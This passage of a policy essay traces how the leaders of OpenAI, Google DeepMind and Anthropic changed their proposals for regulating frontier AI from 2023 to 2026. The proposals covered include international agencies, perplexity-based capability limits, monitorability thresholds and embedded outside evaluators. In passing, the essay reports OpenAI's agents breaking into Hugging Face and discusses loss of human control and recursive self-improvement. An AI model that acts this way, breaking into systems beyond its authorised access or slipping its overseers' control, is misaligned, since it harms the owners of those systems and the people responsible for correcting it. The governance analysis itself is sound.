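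### The agency returns

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We expect the world may need something like an IAEA," he said, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. He wanted such a body to coordinate countries' work on AI and, above all, to respond quickly as circumstances changed.

The wording is close to that of the 2023 post, but weaker. OpenAI's founders had written that the world was "likely to eventually need" such a body, and had listed its powers to inspect, audit and restrict. In Delhi Altman replaced "likely" with "may" and talked about coordination more than inspection. Yet he now thought the danger could come much sooner. In 2023 he thought it conceivable that AI would outdo experts in most domains within ten years. In Delhi he said that early versions of true superintelligence could be only a couple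 of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centers could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. If Altman's forecast was right, governments had about three years to act, whereas they had taken twelve years after Hiroshima to found the IAEA.

He also warned that centralizing AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". This warning is somewhat at odds with the joint government project that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023, which would have combined many of the frontier efforts into one.

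In April 2026 Altman added a role for international agencies to OpenAI's official principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to ensure they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is effectively a pause, and a bigger concession than anything in his 2025 testimony, but he does not say who would decide when such a period begins or ends. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but the document does not mention that he had changed his mind about licensing since 2023.

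At the G7 summit in June, lab leaders asked for a standards body led by the United States. In September Altman made the case to the UN Security Council. Anthropic's Jack Clark had spoken at the Council's first meeting on AI three years earlier. France called the September meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke first, and Altman said he largely agreed with him but saw two main dangers instead of three: people could lose control of the future to AI, and AI could concentrate power in too few hands.

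Altman's demands that day were strict in principle. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. He also wanted rapid incident reporting, secure channels between governments and technical experts, and common standards for testing and oversight so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.

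If Altman meant the first demand literally, it would end frontier training, because nobody can show that a frontier model carries no risk. A company could follow the second demand. It resembles his 2023 statement to Hawley that a model should meet safety standards "before training", and it would apply to a lab earlier than a license to release a model would.

Altman's position does not specify who would decide whether a company may go ahead with a new model. Three months earlier, he had lobbied against letting the government approve releases. It would be strange to let the government approve a model that does not exist yet if it may not approve a finished one that its experts can test. The alternative is for the company to decide for itself, perhaps after hearing from outside assessors. Altman told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and promised that OpenAI would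 do so again, but a company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it chooses.

In October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Describing this proposal doesn't mean he favored it, and it is hard to reconcile with what he had just told the Security Council about the concentration of power. But it shows how extreme the industry's alternatives to an agreement had become.

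### A limit set by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure of AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should use it to compare their models and base shared safety standards on it (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next token (a short piece of text) are, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 10, the predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity equals e^loss, so it carries the same information as the loss that OpenAI's researchers forecast for GPT-4.

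Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does. Altman backed him the same day, calling Pachocki's essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

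OpenAI also published results for 13 of its own models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

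The change of pace matters a lot to anyone setting a limit. Suppose that developers agree to stop when log-perplexity is 0.1 below that of today's best model (an invented figure). The time until they reach the limit is:

t = 0.1 / r

where r is the yearly fall. At the old rate they would have had about four and a half years to prepare the safeguards. At the new rate they have less than eight months.

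Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold because it directly reflects improvements in algorithms, which make compute thresholds go out of date. Someone at METR who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tenobrus said that perplexity may not be exactly the right measure for pacing, but is much better than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

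It may also help with a problem that Altman's 2023 plan never solved. A lab can't test a model's abilities before training it, but can forecast its perplexity, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss. So a lab could, in principle, be required to show before a training run that the model would stay within the limit.

The difficulties start when two labs compare scores. Labs cut text into tokens in different ways, and that changes the result. Take a passage on which two models have the same total loss, 100, so that they predict it equally well. One cuts it into 50 tokens and the other into 100:

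| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Model B | 100 | 1 | 2.7 |

Model B isn't better, though it looks far better. Labs could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead, but they would still have to agree on a text. If they published the text, it would soon end up in somebody's training data. If they kept it secret, somebody would have to hold it and run the tests. OpenAI avoided the question by using its own private code, so nobody outside the company can check its figures.

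Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The second weakness is more serious because a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while making its models more capable by training them to reason better. Detecting those gains would require "other measurements", which nobody has specified.

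### The post of 30 November

Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the three people who wrote the 2023 post, made Pachocki's idea company policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give keeping people in control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, sets out the post's two principles:

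1. Developers should agree on limits to how far superintelligence can surpass people. They could loosen these limits as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow.
2. Before going past each capability threshold, a developer should have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards.

The two executives call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can reliably keep track of what a model is doing (monitorability).

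Their reasoning has changed since 2023, when the founders treated the technical problem of making superintelligence safe as an open research question and said that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Altman and Brockman now write that even if developers align an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They also say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

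The limit concerns the distance between AI and people, but perplexity compares one model with another and doesn't show how far either is from a person. Someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to, say, a model that its builders can still supervise, and the answer might change with the tools those builders have.

The post does not specify a first threshold, a timetable, a body to check whether a developer has met the threshold, or a penalty for ignoring it. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards are essential so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The same competitive pressure led Google to rush out a chatbot in 2023. But a standard relieves that pressure only if rivals expect one another to follow it. Without a penalty, a lab caught cheating would suffer only embarrassment, so even good detection would hardly help.

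### OpenAI's proposals of 2023 and 2026 compared

| | May 2023 | February to September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An international authority, "eventually" | The world "may need" something like the IAEA | None; developers agree on limits |
| Inspection | The authority inspects systems, requires audits and tests compliance | Countries compare evidence and verify compliance; government testers get more money | Developers demonstrate their safeguards; no checker named |
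| Licensing | Altman asks the Senate for a license; the post exempts models below a high threshold | Altman lobbies against required approval | No license, but proof of safeguards before each step up |
| Limits on growth | A fixed rate per year, as one option | No training without a strong case for human control | Limits on how far AI surpasses people, which can loosen |
| China | No country named | A warning against control by one country | "Every frontier lab", which would include China's |
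| Enforcement | The American agency revokes licenses; the authority restricts deployment, with no sanction named | Lehane asks Congress for mandatory national rules | None |

Only the limits on growth became more specific. In 2023 OpenAI offered a yearly limit on capability growth as one of two ways for the leading developers to coordinate, but it had no way to measure capability. By November 2026 it had a candidate measure and a different kind of limit. A yearly limit lets capability rise each year whether or not anyone has made progress on safety. Under the new plan, a lab waits at each threshold until its safeguards are ready, however long that takes. This fits Altman's 2023 complaint about a "calendar-clock pause" better than his own post from the same month did.

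The rest of Altman's proposals became vaguer or disappeared. In his answer to Kennedy, he had asked for an agency, safety standards and independent audits. The November post keeps the standards. Its second principle still sounds like licensing, since a developer would have to prove something before proceeding, but it doesn't name anyone who could refuse permission.

The silence about government is odd, because OpenAI had asked Congress as recently as September for mandatory rules, with testing and independent assessment. Perhaps Altman and Brockman expected the labs to agree on the limits first and governments to write them into law afterwards, as the 2023 post had proposed. If so, they left out the step that had made the earlier proposal international.

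An agreement between labs may also face a legal problem. When Amodei proposed that developers agree to limit the pace of progress, he warned that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He was presumably referring to competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan as an agreement between labs. The labs might not be free to make that agreement without government approval.

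China's place in these proposals was unclear in 2023 and is hardly clearer now. An agreement among frontier labs would be worth much less without the Chinese ones, and neither the 2023 post nor the November one offers them a reason to join. The American labs could sign alone, but each would then have to decide what to do when a Chinese competitor approached the limit, a case the November post doesn't address either.

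### Hassabis brings the watchdog forward

In 2023, Hassabis proposed starting with a scientific panel, then adding a research laboratory and, "maybe", "one day", a body to audit AI systems. By July 2026, the UN had a panel. Axios reported that month that Hassabis was calling for an American-led watchdog that could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

An international auditing body, the last and least certain stage of Hassabis's plan, had become his main request, and he now wanted it to coordinate a slowdown as well. That goes beyond reporting what an audit finds, because the body would have to get competing companies to hold back at the same time. This was closer to the limit on the pace of AI development that OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023. It was also far from the position of Google, DeepMind's parent company, which had told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that existing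 regulators could handle AI.

He had also become more specific about membership, having named no countries in 2023. A watchdog led by the United States would be quicker to set up because most of the leading labs are there, but Ho and colleagues had warned that a small club can make it harder to bring in other countries later. China is the obvious example, and at the Security Council's first meeting on AI it had accused developed countries of building exclusive clubs.

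Google DeepMind asked for strict limits at the end of November, on the same day as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. In May 2023, the leaders of the same three labs had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that contained no remedy.

### Amodei: from a panel to a coalition

In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. That was quite different from the proposal he co-signed in October, which called for an international panel without powers.

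By early 2025 Anthropic was putting more weight on which countries would lead in AI. After the Paris summit that February, it called for more urgency and said the next summit should focus on keeping democracies ahead, the dangers of AI, and its effects on the economy. It expected AI's capabilities to be comparable to those of a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027. In a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic wrote that America and its allies mostly needed to avoid "squandering our advantage".

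In June 2026 Amodei returned to compulsory tests. His essay Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, takes the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, as its model. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party. The testers would look for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological weapons;
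- loss of human control over the system;
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favoritism. Either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could run the tests.

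Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the essay on 10 June. That month, Altman was asking Washington for testers without a veto while Amodei was asking for a veto, although in 2023 Altman was the one who had explicitly asked for licenses.

Amodei presents the proposal as a step beyond disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so Anthropic concluded that the right approach at the time was to require companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. This fairly describes Anthropic's letters on the California bill in 2024 and its support for state disclosure laws in 2025, but not Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, which already proposed compulsory tests and the power to hold back a model that failed. He largely returned to that position, spelling out the four dangers and adding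 a compute threshold.

The international part of the essay was new compared with the 2023 panel. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that would work roughly like this:

1. Members share chips and the machines that make them freely with one another, and deny both to adversaries.
2. They coordinate their safety rules, so that a company can meet compatible standards everywhere.
3. They share the economic benefits of AI and defend each other against attacks that use it.
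4. They reject AI-powered repression at home.
5. They admit other countries that are willing to meet the same conditions.

Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no inspectors. Its power would come from chips, as in Altman's 2023 argument to the Senate, and from making it less and less attractive to stay outside. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join. If that proved impossible, he thought the coalition would leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" the rest.

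The panel proposed in 2023 would have drawn its experts from all over the world, while the coalition starts with like-minded states and treats some of the others as opponents. Both ideas could coexist, and two coauthors of the panel proposal, Cuéllar and Matheny, commented on drafts of the essay. But a government is unlikely to welcome safety advice from countries that have just cut off its supply of chips. China could join the coalition only by giving up the use of AI for repression, which its leaders would probably see as a demand to change how they govern.

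### Amodei and the speed limit

Amodei dealt with China differently three months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to slow down, chiefly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
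2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He did not insist on this order and expected some steps to be much harder than others. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

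The evaluators are the closest thing to inspectors in any of Amodei's proposals. He cited banking as a precedent, since some regulators post supervisors inside a bank. The evaluators would see more than IAEA inspectors do because they would be there all the time and could watch a model during training. But until a law requires the arrangement, a company can choose its own evaluators and end the arrangement, whereas a state that has signed a safeguards agreement can't simply choose more lenient inspectors.

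The second step is close to the limit on yearly growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. At that time Amodei wanted the United States to get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. He now writes that slowing AI "made little sense back then", because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet he told the Senate in July 2023 that a substantial slowdown "may be a necessary outcome" of rigorous standards. The two statements are just about compatible, because the slowdown he described in 2023 would have been a side effect of testing, while in 2026 he wanted one for its own sake.

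Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Amodei sets out part of his later position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, which outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits meant to rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Governments would set the rules, although a company that wants to sell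 frontier AI drafted the outline.

Anthropic also took some of the steps on its own. It put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A delay of a few weeks is more a test of the idea than a way to slow the industry, but both measures are specific enough for lawmakers to copy. OpenAI's post, published hours later, contains no rule as precise as the 14-day wait.

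Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", but these aims conflict. Under his June position, China could get chips by joining the coalition on the coalition's terms. By the autumn he wanted to work with China whether or not it joined, but still withhold the chips. The IAEA's founders offered help with peaceful nuclear technology alongside the inspections. Without such an exchange, an agreement on AI would have to rest on China's own fear of losing control of AI, or of what America might build if neither side slowed down. That fear may be strong enough, but then the export controls do nothing to help reach an agreement, and they give China a reason to build the chips itself.

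Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development. He writes that doing so is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI goes further in writing, stating that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. But Amodei says that Anthropic would also stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

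### Which calls faded?

Calls for compulsory approval by a national government did fade within about a year. Altman asked for it in May 2023, and fifteen months later OpenAI was opposing a California bill milder than his request. Microsoft, which had wanted a licensing agency, opposed the bill too. In July 2023 Amodei asked for tests that could block a release, and in July 2024 Anthropic urged California to let companies decide what their safety plans should contain. Amodei renewed his request in June 2026, but Altman has not renewed his.

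The claim that the leaders abandoned their 2023 positions is less accurate for international bodies. Altman used almost the same words about the IAEA in 2026 as in 2023. Amodei never asked for an international authority in 2023, so he had no such position to abandon, and his later proposals give governments much more to do than his panel would have. The claim is least accurate for Hassabis, who asked for little at first and put off the difficult part to an unspecified date, but wanted it by 2026.

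## Why did the calls fade in 2024?

Lab leaders in the United States retreated in two steps, probably for different reasons. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it. Tougher competition and the arrival of an actual bill probably both contributed. Then in May 2025, Altman told the Senate that prior approval of models would be "disastrous". By then Washington had a new administration, OpenAI needed far more money, and Chinese labs had nearly caught up, so it is hard to say how much the politics mattered.

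A simple inequality helps to keep the possible causes apart. A leader has reason to repeat a call for regulation if:

p × B > c

Here p is the chance that one more appeal changes what governments do, B is how much the leader would benefit from the resulting rule, and c is how much money, speed or goodwill he loses by making the appeal. Anything that caused the calls to fade must have lowered p or B, or raised c.

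### No government wanted an agency

By the autumn of 2024, further calls by chief executives for an AI equivalent of the IAEA looked very unlikely to succeed. Schumer's Senate roadmap had left out a licensing agency in May, and the UN's advisory body decided in September against recommending an international agency.

Hassabis sounded discouraged at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that "it seems to be very difficult for the world to do." He compared it to climate change, as he had in 2023.

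But a lack of interest from governments should only make a leader go quiet. In 2024, California's legislature was considering milder rules than Altman had requested, so the chance of regulation was suddenly quite large, and OpenAI wrote to oppose them. Government indifference explains the silence about an international authority much better than it explains the change of mind about national rules.

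Governments and companies also influenced each other. Governments are unlikely to take up an expensive idea when the people who proposed it have stopped pressing for it, and OpenAI's founders had never named a date or a country.

### Rivals caught up with GPT-4

When Altman called for AI licensing in May 2023, no rival had a model as good as GPT-4. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini had roughly matched it. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close, so anyone with enough hardware could run and modify it. That October Miles Brundage, who was leaving his job as OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most.

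A lab with a smaller lead is more likely to lose it to a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a government review takes three months and rivals don't have to wait. A lab that was a year ahead would still be nine months ahead afterwards, but a lab that was two months ahead would be a month behind.

However, a license for all American frontier labs would also delay OpenAI's American rivals. Only foreign labs and people who modify open-weight models would avoid the delay. Tougher competition should therefore make a national license less attractive and an international authority more attractive, because the authority would bind more competitors. Altman made only the first half of this argument in 2025. According to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, he told senators that if regulation kept OpenAI from building what people want, "people will use a better product made from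 somebody else".

Brundage drew the opposite conclusion from the same competition. He wrote that companies cut corners on safety partly because they assume their rivals will do the same and have no way to check. He wanted regulation, and ways for a company to prove that its models are safe without revealing its secrets. Competition can lead a lab to support regulation or oppose it, so it can't be the whole explanation for why the calls faded. But by 2024 it had increased how much a lab stood to lose if it misjudged a rule that left some rivals out.

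### OpenAI after the board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, and he was back within five days.

The crisis changed OpenAI's board. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, lost his seat, as did two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Bret Taylor, formerly chairman of Twitter, and the economist Larry Summers joined Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed. Both newcomers had a reputation for being friendlier to investors, according to Fortune (2023). When OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November (Metz, 2023), he and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board.

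"Governance of superintelligence", OpenAI's 2023 post, lists three authors and thanks six other people. At least five of the nine had left the company by the end of October 2024.

| Person | Part in the 2023 post | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Author | Dismissed on 17 November 2023; back within five days |
| Greg Brockman | Author | Resigned in protest and came back with Altman; took leave from August 2024 |
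| Ilya Sutskever | Author | Lost his board seat in November 2023; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Thanked | Left in October 2023 for Britain's AI Safety Institute |
| Helen Toner | Thanked | Lost her board seat in November 2023 |
| John Schulman | Thanked | Announced on 5 August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Thanked | Announced his departure on 23 October 2024 |
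| Wojciech Zaremba | Thanked | Still at OpenAI in August 2024 |
| Anna Makanju | Thanked | Still in the leadership team in November 2023 |

The date of Schulman's move to Anthropic comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) lists Zaremba among the three cofounders who remained at OpenAI.

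Other safety staff left too. OpenAI dissolved its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, when the team's two heads, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 (Fortune (2024)). Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left by August.

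Kokotajlo gave the clearest account of how these departures could have changed OpenAI's lobbying. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, while people focused mainly on AGI safety had less and less say. He recalled that the plan in 2022 had been to test models for long-term dangers, get companies to promise what they would do if a model crossed a threshold, and then use the results as a template for laws. OpenAI's founders proposed much the same order in their 2023 post. Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

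The evidence that the board crisis was a fight over safety is weaker. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. However, OpenAI released only a summary, and the committee that oversaw the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back.

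Trust and safety are hard to separate in this case. Sutskever reportedly said he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI" (Fortune (2025)). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified under oath in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman had described such a board to senators in June 2023.

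The people in the table didn't all leave for the same reason, and some of their reasons don't fit the theory that the company pushed out its advocates of regulation:

- Leung left a month before the crisis and took a large pay cut. She wanted a public body to judge AI models, outside the companies that build them, according to Perrigo.
- Schulman wanted to do hands-on alignment research, and told colleagues he was not leaving for lack of support (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024)).
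- Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company, but for him they had "become too much".

Brundage announced his departure two months after OpenAI wrote to oppose SB 1047, so losing him can't have caused the letter. He didn't champion the large institutional models either, and gave "CERN for AI" as an example of a proposal too vague to judge. Still, three people who knew the subject well had concluded that they could do more elsewhere, and Altman had fewer colleagues who would remind him of what he had asked for.

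### Money, electricity and permits

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) links the company's need for outside money to its shift toward profit. Investors who paid that price are betting on future models, which a licensing agency could stop OpenAI from releasing.

Data centers made the company depend on government as well. They need land, power plants, transmission lines and imported chips, and officials can speed up or obstruct all of these. In January 2025 Altman stood with Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. When he testified to Congress in May, he and the other executives asked for easier permits, more electricity and protection from a patchwork of state laws. An executive who wants all that from a deregulating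 government will find it harder to ask for a new regulator too.

OpenAI already depended on investors in 2023, which weakens this explanation. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the company before Altman called for licensing, and Amodei also needed investors when he called for compulsory tests. Needing capital doesn't by itself turn a company against licensing, though the much larger sums of 2024 and 2025 may have done so.

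### Investors, the election and China

Venture capitalists had opposed this kind of regulation from the start, and in 2024 they organized against it. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, campaigned against SB 1047. Its two founders endorsed Trump in July, the same month that the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

The campaigns grew after the election. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law (Fortune (2026)). Brockman had signed the 2023 call for an international authority. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of California's SB 53, and of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to target critics. These episodes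 show how far some people at OpenAI had moved from the 2023 calls, but they came too late to explain why the calls faded in 2024.

The election is a good explanation for the hearing of May 2025. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that senators had mainly discussed how to rein AI in at the 2023 hearing, and how to build more of it in 2025. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". At about the same time, a House committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into its budget proposal. In that setting, a witness who asked for a licensing agency would have annoyed the majority (a high c) with almost no chance of success (a p close to zero).

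Altman explained his change of view to Brian Schatz of Hawaii. He still thought some policy was good, but "as I've learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that it could go too far. He also complained that OpenAI's releases took longer in the EU. Perhaps he became more cautious about policy after two years of dealing with regulators, but this view also suited the new majority, and we can't tell from his testimony alone which of the two moved him.

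Rivalry with China affects an international agency most directly. An inspectorate needs both countries to take part, and a senator who sees AI as a race will not want Chinese inspectors in American data centers or American labs slowing down on Beijing's say-so. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the best American models. When senators asked Altman that May how far ahead the United States was, he said, "not a huge amount of time".

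But Altman had already made this argument in 2023, when he warned the Senate that a badly run agency could let China get ahead, and he asked for the agency anyway. By October 2024 he and Amodei had argued publicly that democracies had to prevail over China in AI. Brundage disagreed. He thought China would probably stay behind but could still build very sophisticated systems, so the two sides would have to cooperate. He wrote that treating AI as a zero-sum race would encourage labs to cut corners and even make an attack on Taiwan more likely.

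The order of events also doesn't fit the idea that China was the main obstacle. If it had been, Altman should have dropped the international authority for good and supported the American license for longer, since the US government can license American labs without China's agreement. Instead, he mentioned an agency like the IAEA again in February 2026 and was lobbying against required approval that June.

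### Comparing the leaders and the years

Hassabis faced most of the same pressures as Altman. Google was competing with OpenAI for users, and both companies were dealing with the same administration and watching the same Chinese labs. Yet Hassabis told Axios in Paris that rules for AI had "to be international", three months before Altman used the word "disastrous". So competition, China and indifferent governments were not enough on their own to make a lab leader stop calling for international rules.

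Hassabis's constancy and Altman's reversal are only partly comparable, because they are partly about different things and the two men were in different positions. Google's advertising business pays for Hassabis's research, so he doesn't have to raise money from investors. Google's lobbyists look after its interests in Washington, and the company itself opposed SB 1047. Hassabis had never asked for an American license, so he had no such request to take back. What he kept asking for also committed him to little. He told Axios that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to be involved, but he had no specific recipe for getting them to cooperate.

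Anthropic is a better comparison for 2024. It had no board crisis, and it gained some of the safety researchers OpenAI lost. Leike had joined by the time Anthropic wrote its first letter about SB 1047, and Schulman joined in August. Anthropic still backed away from compulsory tests in July, and Microsoft backed away from licensing without losing its safety staff. So companies retreated even without an upheaval like OpenAI's. That upheaval might help explain why OpenAI opposed the amended bill while Anthropic cautiously supported it.

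The return of the calls in 2026 offers another test, because a cause that had disappeared by then would be a strong suspect.

| Candidate cause | Did it affect Hassabis? | In place by August 2024? | Gone by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government interest | Yes | Mostly, but California had a bill | Partly; Washington still rejected global rules |
| Competition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Upheaval at OpenAI | No | Yes | No; Altman and Brockman still ran the company |
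| Capital and data centers | Much less | Yes, and growing | No |
| Washington's mood | Yes | Only the campaigns | Partly |
| Rivalry with China | Yes | Yes; stronger from January 2025 | No |

None of the six possible causes had clearly gone away. They could still explain the fade, because something else may have outweighed them. A frightening incident or a sudden jump in capability raises both the value of a rule (B) and the chance that governments will listen (p), so p × B can exceed c even if c has not fallen.

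The dates suggest that AI capability first prompted the new proposals. Altman made his remarks in Delhi in February 2026, and Amodei called for a government veto in June. By 14 July, Hassabis had proposed an American-led body to vet models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). About a week later, the press reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so none of the three proposals can have been a response to that news.

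The break-in probably explains why so many leaders then spoke at once. On 12 September, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). That week Altman called the break-in OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He also said he had not expected a model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, so soon (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Not everyone in the industry joined in, and some tech leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety alone (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

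Competition had not let up. In October Altman told OpenAI's staff that he preferred an agency like the IAEA to a merger of the leading labs, and that he opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop the others. But he said OpenAI could not give up ground to competitors such as Anthropic while it waited for everyone to agree. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) recounts the talk, based on The Information's report. A leader can evidently ask for a common limit while competing, though competition may keep him from slowing down before there is one.

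Washington's influence is harder to judge. Trump rejected global control of AI in the same week that Altman and Amodei called for cooperation at the UN (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)), so they were willing to make the call despite his opposition. But his administration had agreed to talk to China and, as The Information reported in October, was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". These steps made asking for rules less of an affront than it had been in May 2025.

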